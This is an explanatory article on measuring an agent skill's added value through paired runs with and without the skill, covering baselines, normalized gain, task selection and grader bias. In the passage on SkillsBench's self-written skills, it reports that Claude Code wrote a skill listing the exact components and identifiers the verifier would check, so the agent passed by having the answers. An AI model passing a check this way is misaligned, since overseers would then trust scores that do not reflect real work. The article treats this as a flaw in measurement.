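# Measuring how much a skill adds to an AI agent's performance

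## What an agent skill is and what its added value means

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent can load to improve its work on a particular kind of task. A skill might cover filling in PDF forms, preparing a company's monthly accounts, or reviewing code by a team's house rules. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and public code repositories now hold millions of skill files. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that earlier evaluations found that some skills raised the share of tasks an agent completes, some had no effect, and some lowered it. Anyone who installs or publishes a skill therefore has reason to measure what it adds.

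### An agent at work

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools and seeing their results. A language model alone only produces text. Suppose a company wants an agent to fill in its empty monthly expense spreadsheet from a folder of forty receipts. The agent has to enter each receipt on its own row, give it the right cost code and add up the totals. It might list the files, read the first few receipts, write a short program to enter the rows, run it, get an error message and fix the program.

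The *harness* is the software around the model that makes this possible. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that connects the model to its environment by offering tools, managing files, running scripts, returning results, and finding and loading any skills. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.

The *workspace* is everything the agent has available during the run, here the receipts, the spreadsheet, the tools and any other skills on the machine. The run produces a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. At the end a *verifier*, an ordinary program, opens the saved workbook and checks that it has forty rows, valid cost codes and a correct total. It returns a pass, a fail or a score. This verifier checks only the finished workbook, so an agent that worked clumsily still passes if the workbook is correct.

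### What the folder holds and how it loads

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. According to Agent Skills, the website of the format's open standard, the file starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. Most skills are short. Li and colleagues measured about 767,000 of them and found a median SKILL.md of 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

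The folder could in principle hold far more text than a model can take in at once, so harnesses load it in three stages:

1. **Discovery.** At startup the harness puts only the name and description of each skill in front of the model. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a page of developer documentation, puts the cost at about 100 tokens per skill.
2. **Activation.** When a request matches the description, the agent opens SKILL.md and reads the full instructions, normally under 5,000 tokens.
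3. **Execution.** The agent follows the instructions and opens reference files or runs scripts as it needs them. A script's code stays out of the model's context, and only its output goes in.

For the expense workbook, the company might write a skill with a page of steps, a list of its cost codes, a guide to foreign currencies and a script that checks the finished rows. The agent starts with one line about each of its skills, including this one. It gets the request, opens SKILL.md, and looks up the cost codes when it reaches that step. It runs the checking script and gets back a message that row 17 has an unknown code. If every receipt is domestic, the agent doesn't open the currency guide, so the guide's text takes up none of its context.

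All of this depends on the agent opening the skill. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, point out that the model selects skills probabilistically and that no compiler or type checker verifies the choice. The agent may not open a good skill if its description is vague, and unclear instructions can lead to incomplete work without any error message. A run "with the skill" is therefore one in which the skill was available, even though the agent may not have read past its description.

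### Skills, prompts, retrieval, tools and fine-tuning

Unlike a prompt, which applies to one conversation, a skill stays on disk and loads again whenever a similar task comes up. Some harnesses also have a standing instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, which loads regardless of the task. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends writing a skill when a user keeps pasting the same checklist into the chat, or when part of CLAUDE.md "has grown into a procedure rather than a fact".

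Document retrieval means searching a collection and putting the relevant passages into the model's context. It mostly supplies facts, whereas a skill supplies a way of doing something and can include code for doing it. The two sometimes overlap. The list of cost codes would also work as a retrieved document, but the folder is a skill because it includes the steps for applying the list.

A tool is a smaller unit than a skill. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search or a file write, that makes no decisions of its own. It defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface for calling it. In a SKILL.md folder, the description roughly serves as the condition for when the skill applies, and the instructions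 and scripts are the policy. The idea of a skill is much older than language models. Jiang and colleagues trace it to theories of procedural memory in cognitive science (knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing facts) and to "options" in reinforcement learning, which are reusable courses of action with a start and a stop condition.

Fine-tuning trains the model further and changes its internal parameters. Skills leave those parameters unchanged; *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls them "external artifacts". This makes a skill's added value easier to measure, because the same model can attempt the same task with the skill's folder removed.

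### Where skills came from and how many there are

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format on October 16, 2025, and compared building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18. Willison (2025), a software developer, blogged the next day that OpenAI was missing from the list of supporters, then added on December 20 that OpenAI had put skills into the Codex documentation. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* now states that Codex skills build on the open standard and describes the same staged loading. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* has listed 33 products that support the format, including Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Mistral Vibe.

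The supply of skills grew even faster. In July 2026 Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories. About half were byte-for-byte copies of another file, which leaves 1,877,981 distinct texts. The true number is higher because the search missed private repositories and some public ones. Earlier in the year, Li and colleagues had counted 2,014,000 skills, up from about 37,000 in January. Most of those were marketplace listings, so comparing the two totals doesn't give a growth rate.

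Neither total is evidence that the skills work. Anyone can copy a folder in seconds without testing it, and some public skills are malicious. Of the 113,972 complete records that Cheng and colleagues gathered from two marketplaces in August 2026, 43% had fewer than 100 downloads. Huang and colleagues studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and found little in them about checking results or recovering from failures.

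### Added value as a difference

The natural measure of a skill is how much better an agent does with it than without it. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because of chance in the model's sampling of words, in the servers that run it, or in the environment. The comparison is therefore between *expected* scores, the averages that very many runs would approach.

Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of evaluation designs, sets this out in the notation of causal inference. Write μ₁(x) for the expected score on task x with the skill and μ₀(x) for the expected score on that task without it. Then

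skill lift = average over all tasks x of [ μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) ]

If the verifier returns only pass or fail, the expected scores are pass rates and the lift is in percentage points (pp). The runs without the skill are the *baseline*. A skill's name and description can change an agent's behavior even when the agent never opens the skill, as Zhang notes, so the baseline runs must leave out the whole folder, including the description.

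The formula means little without a specified agent and set of tasks. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) define lift for a fixed model, harness and harness configuration. The choice of model and harness can affect whether a skill helps. When Cheng and colleagues ran the same skills under nine combinations of model and harness, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 32 of 87 tasks.

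A skill's added value also depends on what else is in the workspace. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) gives the example of a rule for verifying results that is harmless alone but harmful next to a pagination rule that already includes the same check. A lift measured in an empty workspace may therefore not hold once other skills are added.

A skill's lift also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the currency guide in the expense skill raises the pass rate by 30 pp on workbooks with foreign receipts, but the extra reading lowers it by 2 pp on all the others. If half the test workbooks have foreign receipts, the guide's lift is 14 pp. In an office where only one workbook in twenty has them, the lift is 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 2, or −0.4 pp, so that office should leave the guide out.

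Even a well-specified lift can go out of date, because providers update their models. Chettupalli and Dingari state that their certificates apply to the agent as the provider served it during the test.

Zhang also borrows a checklist from clinical trials, where a guideline requires researchers to state the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary measure and how they handle "intercurrent events", which are events that interfere during the trial. For skills, these include an agent opening the instructions and ignoring them, the infrastructure crashing, or a run exhausting its token budget. Dropping such runs changes the question, and so does capping spending. A skill usually makes the agent read more and sometimes makes it work longer, and a plain with-and-without comparison counts any benefit of that extra computation as part of the skill's effect. This is fine for deciding whether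 to switch the skill on, but it doesn't show whether spending the same money on extra attempts without the skill would have helped more.

### Only one outcome per run

A single run can't show whether a skill helped. If an agent fills in the workbook with the skill loaded and the verifier passes it, the agent might have passed without the skill too. Each run happens either with the skill or without it, so we never see the other outcome. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, connect this to what the statistician Paul Holland in 1986 called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A doctor faces the same problem when a patient recovers after taking a pill, because the patient might have recovered without it.

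Unlike doctors, software testers can restore the workspace to its starting state and run the task again without the skill. But this gives them only one random result with the skill and one without it, not the expected scores. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time whether or not it has the skill, so the lift is zero. In a quarter of such pairs, the run with the skill will pass and the other will fail, so the skill will seem to have caused the pass. In another quarter, the reverse will happen, and the skill will seem to have caused the failure. A single pair is therefore weak evidence about its own task, and the average difference over many pairs estimates the lift.

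Guo and colleagues ran 240 such pairs, covering 20 skills for logic problems and medical calculations, with one run on each side:

| Outcome of the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct both with and without the skill | 204 |
| Correct only with the skill | 23 |
| Correct only without the skill | 7 |
| Wrong both ways | 6 |

The model got 227 of 240 right (94.6%) with the skills and 211 (87.9%) without them, so the average lift was 6.7 percentage points. For 204 of the 227 successes with skills, the matching run without a skill also succeeded. A developer who logged only the runs with skills could not tell how much the skills had added.

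The seven losses also count. *SkillGen* (2026), which describes a method for writing skills automatically, calls gains "repairs" and losses "regressions" and scores a skill by its net effect. Here the net effect is 23 minus 7, or 16 of 240 pairs. Rerunning only the tasks the agent had failed without a skill would reveal the repairs but miss every regression.

### Why a high score can hide a useless skill

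Ordinary agent benchmarks report one pass rate for each agent. Li and colleagues object that this combines the effects of the model, the harness and any added material. If one company's agent scores 70% with skills and another's scores 50% without them, the 20-point gap could come from the skills, a better model, a better harness, or some mixture. In *SkillsBench*, the agents with the highest scores were mostly not the ones that gained most from skills.

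The trouble remains when the agent stays the same. Here are invented results for one agent and three skills, each tested on the workbooks it was written for:

| Skill | Pass rate with skill | Pass rate without skill | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| General spreadsheet advice, for standard workbooks | 92% | 92% | 0 pp |
| An elaborate formatting procedure, for standard workbooks | 84% | 92% | −8 pp |
| The company's private cost rules, for workbooks that need them | 40% | 5% | +35 pp |

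The agent already knew how to use a spreadsheet, so its score was good but the general advice added nothing to it. It could not have known the company's private rules, and the skill containing them took it from almost always failing to succeeding in 40% of cases. That rate is low because those workbooks are hard. Someone who saw only the first column would keep the general advice, probably keep the formatting procedure, and discard the only skill worth having.

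## Running the same task with and without the skill

The standard way to measure how much a skill adds is a paired trial, in which the agent attempts the same task with and without the skill while everything else stays the same. *SkillsBench*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses paired trials on 87 tasks.

### One paired trial

One of those tasks asks the agent to pick out places at risk of flooding from U.S. Geological Survey streamflow data. The skill for it names the statistical distribution that the Survey uses for flood frequencies, and gives the function calls for fitting it. A trial goes like this:

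1. Build a fresh container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and software. Here it is a Linux system with fixed processor and memory limits and the streamflow data already in place.
2. For the run with the skill, put the skills folder in the container. For the baseline run, leave the folder out.
3. Give the agent the written instruction, word for word the same in both runs. It describes the required output and never mentions a skill, so the agent has to notice the skill by itself.
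4. Let the agent work until it submits an answer or runs out of time.
5. Run the verifier on the output and record the score.
6. Delete the container, so that nothing carries over into the next run.

BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the benchmark's public dataset page, gives two commands for running a task with and without the skill. They are identical except that one sets the skill mode to "with-skill" and points to the skill folder, while the other sets it to "no-skill".

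The skill raised agents' average score on the flood task from 1.9% to 68.5%. Without it, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution.

Li and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their choice of words. Runs can still differ, so they ran each agent on each task three times with the skill and three times without it. The runs aren't paired, so the tester averages the three scores for each condition and takes the difference between the averages.

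### What has to stay the same

The subtraction isolates the skill only if nothing else differs between the two sides.

| Hold fixed | What goes wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Model, version and reasoning effort | The skill gets credit for a better or harder-working model |
| Harness and its settings | The skill gets credit for better file handling or error recovery |
| Instruction | A hint on one side does the skill's work |
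| Starting files, including version history | One side finds leftovers or a past solution |
| Other skills and tools | The lift includes their effects too |
| Network access | One side can look up the answer |
| Limits on time, spending and retries | One side gets more chances |
| Verifier | A change in grading looks like a change in performance |

Even careful studies sometimes change more than the skill between runs. In a *SkillsBench* side experiment where agents wrote their own skills, the Claude Code runs used the "max" effort setting while their baseline used "high". The extra effort should have favored the self-written skills, but they still did worse than no skill, so the mismatch probably didn't change the conclusion. If they had done a few points better than the baseline, it would have been impossible to tell whether the skills or the extra effort was responsible.

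In the same experiment, Claude Code wrote each skill in the container where a fresh session then attempted the task. On one task about a malfunctioning web page, the skill listed the exact faulty components and the identifiers that the verifier would check. This gave the agent the answers for that one page, and it passed.

The verifier can also change between runs. One task asks for the mass of a 3D-scanned object. Ten days after the self-written runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed that task's verifier to also accept answers based on reading the scan in millimeters, so some of the earlier zeros are due to the old grading. If a tester grades one side before such a change and the other side after it, the change will show up as lift. Testers can avoid this by saving the outputs and regrading both sides with the same verifier.

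An agent may also have access to skills in the baseline condition. *Skill2Env* (2026), which describes a method for generating training tasks from skills, reports scores with "skills off", meaning that the harness stops loading skills automatically but leaves the skill files where the agent can reach them. An agent that lists the directory may read them, and the comparison would then understate what the skills add.

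Timeouts are harder to score. Li and colleagues counted a timeout as a failure only when they had no completed run to replace it, and BenchFlow computes its official scores from runs that did not time out. Both rules apply equally to runs with and without the skill, but they would overstate the benefit of a skill that often makes the agent too slow to finish. Anyone deciding whether to install a skill should count those timeouts as failures.

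### The overall result of SkillsBench

The June 2026 version of *SkillsBench* covers eight domains, including software engineering, natural science, finance and office work. Contributors and reviewers estimated that 81 of the 87 tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

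The average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average gain was 16.2 points in the February version, which had 84 tasks in 11 domains and seven combinations.

"Pass rate" is slightly imprecise here because some runs received partial credit. The rate of full passes rose from 31.3% to 47.7%, nearly the same lift.

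This is good evidence that skills can help a lot, but weaker evidence about any given skill from a marketplace. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality rubric, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general, and the researchers call this an optimistic scenario. Also, 15 of the 18 combinations used the same harness, the open-source OpenHands, so the average result mostly describes how skills work there.

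The models are also no longer the newest. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) tests somewhat later ones on physical tasks with and without skills. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most from skills, with its success rate rising by 52 pp, while Claude Opus 5 gained 20 pp and Kimi K3 gained 19 pp. The tasks and skills are different, so the sizes of these gains aren't comparable with the 16.6 pp, but skills were clearly still useful to newer models.

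### Normalized gain

A lift of 10 pp is a bigger achievement for an agent that starts at 85% than for one that starts at 20%, at least in the sense that the first agent had only 15 pp left to gain. *Normalized gain* takes this into account by dividing the lift by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (pass rate with skill − pass rate without skill) / (100% − pass rate without skill)

Li and colleagues took the formula from Richard Hake, who used it in 1998 to compare physics courses whose students began with different amounts of knowledge. A gain of 100% means the skill eliminated every failure, and a gain of 0% means the pass rate did not change.

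On the *SkillsBench* averages, the lift is 16.6 pp and the room for improvement is 100 − 33.9 = 66.1 pp, so the normalized gain is 16.6 / 66.1 = 25.1%. The paper reports 25.5% because Li and colleagues calculated a separate gain for each of the 18 combinations and then averaged them. An average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

The discrepancy is small here, but it can be large. Suppose a skill raises one agent's pass rate from 20% to 60% and another's from 80% to 84%. The separate gains are 50% and 20%, which average 35%. The mean pass rate goes from 50% to 72%, a gain of 22 / 50 = 44%. A report should state which calculation it used.

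Normalized gain can also reverse a ranking. In *SkillsBench*, MiniMax M2.7 had a slightly larger lift than GPT-5.5 in the same harness, 16.8 pp against 15.8 pp. Its normalized gain was smaller, 20.5% against 32.6%, because it scored only 18.1% without skills, while GPT-5.5 scored 51.5%.

Normalized gain exaggerates small changes when the baseline pass rate is close to 100%. Li and colleagues point out that a rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 10% to 55% both count as a gain of 50%. The distortion is greater for losses. If a skill lowers the pass rate from 95% to 90%, the normalized gain is −100%, because the lift is −5 pp and the room for improvement was only 5 pp. The same loss from a baseline of 10% gives a normalized gain of about −6%. If the baseline is 100%, the formula divides by zero.

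Chance makes this worse. Suppose an agent passes 19 of 20 tasks without the skill. If it passes all 20 with the skill, the normalized gain is 100%, and if it passes 18, the gain is −100%. A difference of one task, which could be chance, therefore shifts the gain by 100 percentage points. For this reason, lift should be the main figure, reported with the baseline, and normalized gain should be at most a supplement.

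### Helper skills and bundles

So far the baseline has been an agent with no skills at all. That is often the wrong comparison. Suppose that the expense skill from the previous section relies on a second skill for reading scanned PDF receipts. Here are invented pass rates for the four possible workspaces:

| Skills in the workspace | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Expense skill only | 25% |
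| PDF skill only | 50% |
| Both | 80% |

For an office that already has the PDF skill, the expense skill adds 80 − 50 = 30 pp. For an office with neither, installing both adds 80 − 20 = 60 pp. A tester who evaluates the expense skill alone in an empty workspace gets 5 pp, and would reject a good skill because the PDF skill was missing. A tester who compares both skills with an empty workspace and credits the expense skill with all 60 pp overstates what it adds.

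In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), who built a system for testing skills at the chipmaker NVIDIA, say that only the skill under test should change in these cases. Any helper or prerequisite skills stay in the workspace in both conditions. If the unit being tested is a bundle or plugin (several related skills that people install together), the whole bundle is present in one condition and absent from the other. This measures the lift of the bundle but can't show which skill was responsible.

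*SkillsBench* mostly tests groups of skills. Only 23 of its 87 tasks come with a single skill. The other 64 come with two or more, and the baseline removes all of them at once. The gain of 16.6 percentage points is therefore the average effect of all the skills supplied with a task.

Kevin and colleagues also include *decoy skills*, meant for other purposes such as sorting through server logs or planning a software release, in both conditions. They argue that an empty baseline inflates lift, because the measured gain then includes the effect of having any skill to find. With decoys, the agent has to look through a list and choose in both conditions. This is also closer to how people work, since few users keep exactly one skill installed. However, the measured lift then depends on which decoys the tester picked, so Kevin and colleagues interpret it as a skill's contribution in a declared workspace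 rather than as a fixed property of the skill.

### When the baseline cannot succeed

Some add-ons give the agent access to something it couldn't otherwise reach. Suppose a plugin contains instructions for checking a company's accounts and a connector to the accounting system. Without the plugin, the agent can't see the accounts, so it fails every task that needs them. If it passes 70% of those tasks with the plugin, the lift is 70 percentage points.

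The 70-percentage-point lift is correct, and it's relevant to a company that has no other way to get at its accounts. But the agent can't reach the accounts without the plugin, so its baseline score was bound to be zero. We therefore can't tell from the lift whether the plugin's instructions are any good, and the plugin's author can raise its average lift just by adding more tasks that need the accounts.

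The remedy depends on what the tester wants to know. To measure the instructions, the tester can leave the connector in place on both sides and withhold only the skill. To measure the connector as a way of working, they can give the baseline agent the same data by another route, such as an exported file. If no other route exists, they can report the pass rate on those tasks separately and describe it as the value of access. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, compares agents with and without extra tools, and similarly reports tasks where a tool could help separately from tasks where none could.

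Adding a tool to an agent also measures something different from replacing an existing tool with it. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every place that calls a given function, and changed only the search tools. One of these was a language server, a program that tracks where each function in a codebase is defined and used. With plain text search, the agent scored 0.706 on a scale that combines accuracy and completeness. It scored 0.778 with the language server instead, and 0.706 again with both. A tester who only added the language server would have concluded that it didn't help accuracy, while one who replaced text search with it would have recommended it. The test covered just five functions, so the exact scores are uncertain.

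Scoring can also make the baseline fail by construction. Kevin and colleagues combine six measures into one score between 0 and 1, and they found an average lift of 0.213 across 947 pairs of runs. The largest rise was in a measure of skill use, which includes a check that the agent opened the expected SKILL.md file. A baseline agent can't pass that check because it doesn't have the file. The lift on the two measures of the result itself was 0.180, which is still substantial and is the better number for deciding whether the skills helped.

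The opposite failure also occurs. Some of the skills in that study call internal company services that the test container can't reach, so they have little chance to help. The comparison is still fair in a narrow sense, because both sides face the same network. BenchFlow avoids part of the problem by leaving 14 task packages out of the default benchmark because they need login credentials or don't work with its integrations. As a result, *SkillsBench* provides less evidence about skills whose main value is connecting to an outside system.

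### The same method beyond skills

The paired trial works for anything a tester can add to an agent and then remove. One example is AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that developers put in a code repository, like CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 programming tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such a file. They ran four coding agents on each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by a language model. They deleted the version history for these tasks because an agent might have found the real fix there. They left web access on, but checked for cheating by hand and found none.

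The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered it by 2%, which chance could also explain. Costs rose by about a fifth.

The agents followed the instructions in the files, but this mostly didn't lead to more correct solutions. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. The choice of baseline probably explains part of the lack of improvement. An agent without AGENTS.md still has the code and any other documentation in the repository, so the comparison measures only the benefit of what the agent couldn't learn from those. For example, an overview of the folders adds little when the agent can list them itself.

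In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller test with tighter controls. He deleted AGENTS.md from the workspace in every condition and put its text directly into the prompt for the runs meant to have it, so no agent could find the file by accident or read it twice. He also blocked access to GitHub and removed later commits from the history. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex's pass rate fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would often have missed even a large effect, so it mainly serves as support for the larger study.

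Tools can fare better, depending on the task. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, gave Claude Code a searchable map of the repository, for instance one that shows which functions call which. The baseline agent kept its ordinary tools for reading and searching files, so it could find everything that the map showed, only more laboriously. They tried five kinds of map:

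| Task | Without a map | With a map (range over five kinds) | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the file behind a Linux bug, in ten guesses | 71.7% | 75.7% to 82.9% | 25% to 39% fewer |
| Fix a reported problem in the code | 49.0% | 44.3% to 50.6% | 17% to 26% fewer |

The maps helped the agent find the right file but did not reliably help it write the fix. Their only clear benefit on the second task was a lower cost per attempt, which a tester who recorded only the pass rate would have missed.

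Even this study did not test the map alone. The agents with a map also received a prompt that steered them toward using it, and the baseline agents did not, so the differences in the table show the combined effect of the map and the prompt. To separate the two, Sepidband and colleagues would have needed another condition in which agents had the map but received the baseline prompt.

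## Choosing the tasks and the graders

The choice of tasks and grader can change the lift measured in a paired trial as much as the skill itself does. If the tasks are so easy that the agent already succeeds without the skill, the trial will show no lift. If the grader gives points for reading the skill, agents that have it will score higher even when their work is no better.

### Where the tasks come from

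*SkillsBench* is a fixed public suite. Li and colleagues started with 400 submissions from 142 contributors and kept 87. Each task needed a human-written instruction and a reference solution that passed the verifier, and reviewers rejected tasks with toy data or made-up scenarios. A fixed suite is good for comparing agents because everyone runs the same tasks. It's less useful to someone who has just written a skill for their company's expense workbooks, because none of the 87 tasks covers that skill.

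A tester can instead have a model generate tasks from the skill itself. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, describe such a method, which they developed at the company Tessl:

1. One agent reads the skill and works out what its tasks would require, such as a command-line program or a database.
2. Another agent writes realistic requests, finds or makes the input files, and writes two scoring rubrics worth 100 points each. The goal-completion rubric covers whether the output is right. The instruction-following rubric covers whether the agent worked the way the skill prescribes.
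3. A checking agent discards tasks that are ambiguous, can't run, or give away the rubric in their wording.
4. The agent under test attempts each task with and without the skill, and never sees the rubrics.
5. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each attempt against both rubrics.

Applying this method to about 500 public skills produced about 1,000 tasks. Testing 19 combinations of model and harness on those tasks took about 38,000 runs.

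One of the skills covers the command-line program of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The program was renamed from huggingface-cli to hf. In the task, the agent has to fix a broken script that uses the old program. Without the skill, the agent kept using the old name for every operation, and with the skill it switched to the new one. The instruction-following rubric gave 10 points for removing the old name everywhere and another 10 for using one exact new command.

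With skills, the average instruction-following score across the 19 combinations rose from 45.6 to 70.8, while goal completion rose only from 84.4 to 89.9. About four-fifths of the overall gain came from instruction following. Shaposhnikov and colleagues call such a gain "expected by construction". The rubric comes from the skill's text, so an agent without the skill has to guess the preferences of the skill's author. If a skill told agents to name every output file after a bird, the rubric would check for bird names and the skill would show a large lift.

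This is still worth measuring for a company that wants agents to follow its conventions, but it isn't evidence that the work improved in any other way. Goal completion comes closer to measuring that, but these tasks were too easy to show a large improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.3 without skills, so it could gain at most 6.7 points, and it gained 4.2.

Two other choices affect these results. The agents with skills also received a notice that relevant skills were installed, so the lift includes the effect of that notice. Two-thirds of the skills the researchers collected need login credentials. They kept these skills because an agent can often write a valid solution without the credentials. But nobody can run the solution against the real service without credentials, so the judge has to decide from the code and the logs whether it would work.

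The third source of tasks is the skill's author. Kevin and colleagues designed their evaluation system, ACES, around cases that the author writes and keeps in the skill's folder. Each case has a prompt, a reference answer and a list of behaviors that the agent should show, such as asking the user before deleting anything. Authors who don't want to start from nothing can have a model draft four kinds of case. For a skill that handles the version-control program Git, they look like this:

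| Kind of case | Example prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "use git-skill to pull latest" | Whether the skill works when the user names it |
| Implicit | "sync my repo with origin" | Whether the agent picks the skill from its description |
| Contextual | "I'm preparing a release and need to pick up the latest main" | Whether it still does so in a wordier request |
| Negative control | "what is the capital of France?" | Whether the agent leaves the skill alone |

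The explicit case is awkward for the baseline because the prompt tells the agent to use a skill it doesn't have. The negative controls need separate reporting because a good skill should have no lift on them. If a skill has a lift of 40 pp on the other three kinds and zero on the negative controls, the average over all four is 30 pp, even though zero is the right result for the controls.

Skill authors know what their skill is for, so the test cases they write are likely to be relevant. But the same person writes the skill, the cases and the grading criteria, which could bias the results toward the skill. One feature of ACES could add to this bias. After a first round of runs, the system can replace a case's reference answer with the agent's own final answer and add the agent's tool calls to the expected behaviors, as long as they fit the author's intent. Kevin and colleagues found that this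 made the judge's scores less variable. But if the agent had the skill in the saved run, the baseline agent will lose points for harmless differences from that run.

One task per skill is too few to show that the skill works on a whole class of tasks. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, has several tasks per skill that apply the same method to different inputs. If a skill has enough tasks, a developer can use some to revise it and the others to test it.

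### When the skill contains the answers

The expense skill should list the company's cost codes, but it shouldn't say that receipt 17 belongs under code 6140. Including that answer would raise the skill's lift on one test folder but wouldn't help with the following month's receipts.

*SkillsBench* forbids skills that contain a task's filenames, constants or expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve it. An AI agent checks every submission for such leaks, and Li and colleagues reject the ones that fail. They also require contributors to write skills independently of the benchmark, from public repositories or their own professional experience.

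These checks catch copied answers better than they catch tailored advice. Li and colleagues looked at what the skills had in common in the ten tasks with the largest lifts. One skill stated the exact file-format constraint that its task's verifier inspects, and three others stated the mathematical property that theirs test. This may be ordinary expertise, since a specialist would also know the standard format, but someone who has seen the verifier can also choose the facts that earn points. The four tasks had lifts between 55.6 and 66.7 pp, and setting all four lifts to zero would lower the benchmark's average lift only from 16.6 to 13.8 pp.

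A verifier can also favor the skill without any leak. In the 3D-scan task, the benchmark's skill includes a warning not to assume that the scan is in millimeters. The verifier originally rejected answers based on that assumption, although it was defensible, so some of the lift could have come from the skill revealing which reading the test's author intended. The maintainers later changed the verifier to accept the millimeter reading.

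The best protection is to have different people write the skill and the tasks, with neither seeing the other's work, but this is rarely practical for a small team. An easier substitute is to finish the skill, then test it on real requests that arrive afterwards.

### When only the tasks that show a difference survive

Reviewers for *SkillsBench* ran candidate tasks with and without skills and rejected those with "no measurable separation between conditions". They also rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. This makes sense for a benchmark that compares agents, because a task that every agent passes with and without skills can't show which agents use skills well. But it removes the tasks on which skills make no difference, so the average lift on the remaining tasks overstates how much skills help with ordinary work.

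To see how much this could matter, suppose the reviewers removed R tasks for this reason, and that those tasks had an average lift of r. Then

average lift over all tasks = (87 × 16.6 + R × r) / (87 + R)

If the removed tasks had no lift at all (r = 0), the results are:

| Tasks removed for showing no difference | Average lift over kept and removed tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 pp |
| 29 | 12.4 pp |
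| 87 | 8.3 pp |
| 313 | 3.6 pp |

The last row is an extreme case because it treats all 313 rejected submissions as tasks on which skills do nothing. Reviewers rejected submissions for many reasons, including unrealistic scenarios and broken tests. Li and colleagues don't report how many they rejected for lack of separation, so we can't correct the 16.6 pp figure. The figure would fall further if the filter also removed tasks on which skills did harm.

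The filter didn't remove every unfavorable task, since 13 of the 87 have a negative lift. But the largest loss is only 7.4 pp, or four fewer passes in 54 runs, while the largest gain is 92.6 pp. Either good skills rarely do much harm, or tasks on which they did were less likely to be included.

Selecting tasks biases the measured lift more if the tester reuses the runs that decided which tasks to keep. Suppose a skill is useless, and the agent passes each of 100 tasks half the time with or without it. The tester runs every task once with the skill and once without, then keeps the tasks that the agent passed only with the skill. About 25 tasks will qualify by luck, and on those runs the skill's lift is 100 percentage points. If the tester runs the same 25 tasks again, the lift will be around zero. Fresh runs remove the bias that comes from luck, but not the bias that comes from dropping tasks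 on which a real skill made no difference.

Some projects deliberately choose tasks on which a skill helps. *Skill-Venus* (2026), which is about helping agents search for skills, keeps a generated task only if it passes a test of the skill's usefulness. For tasks scored with a rubric, every model judge has to find a benefit. Nearly 100,000 tasks passed. This selection is reasonable because a search system needs practice on tasks for which a helpful skill exists. But an average lift on those tasks would be almost no evidence of whether skills help in general.

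A tester who wants that average should fix the list of tasks before running any of them. A tester who has to drop some tasks should report the lift both with and without them.

### Tests, model judges and recorded steps

All 87 tasks in *SkillsBench* use verifiers. A verifier gives the same output the same grade every time, and it usually has no information about whether the agent had a skill. But it can be very literal. In one task, an agent extracted formulas from a PDF, which was the right kind of content, but left some headings in the output file. The file then had six entries instead of five, and the agent failed. A skill with one sentence about the format could turn that failure into a pass, and the lift would look the same as if the skill had taught the agent to read formulas.

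Model judges can grade work that no simple program can, such as a written report. A judge that inflates both sides' scores does little harm to a paired comparison, because the inflation mostly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. But the comparison is biased if the judge inflates one side's scores more. In the study by Shaposhnikov and colleagues, the judge received the agent's log along with its solution, and the log can show whether the agent opened the skill. The judge might have given a higher score to an agent that visibly followed a procedure.

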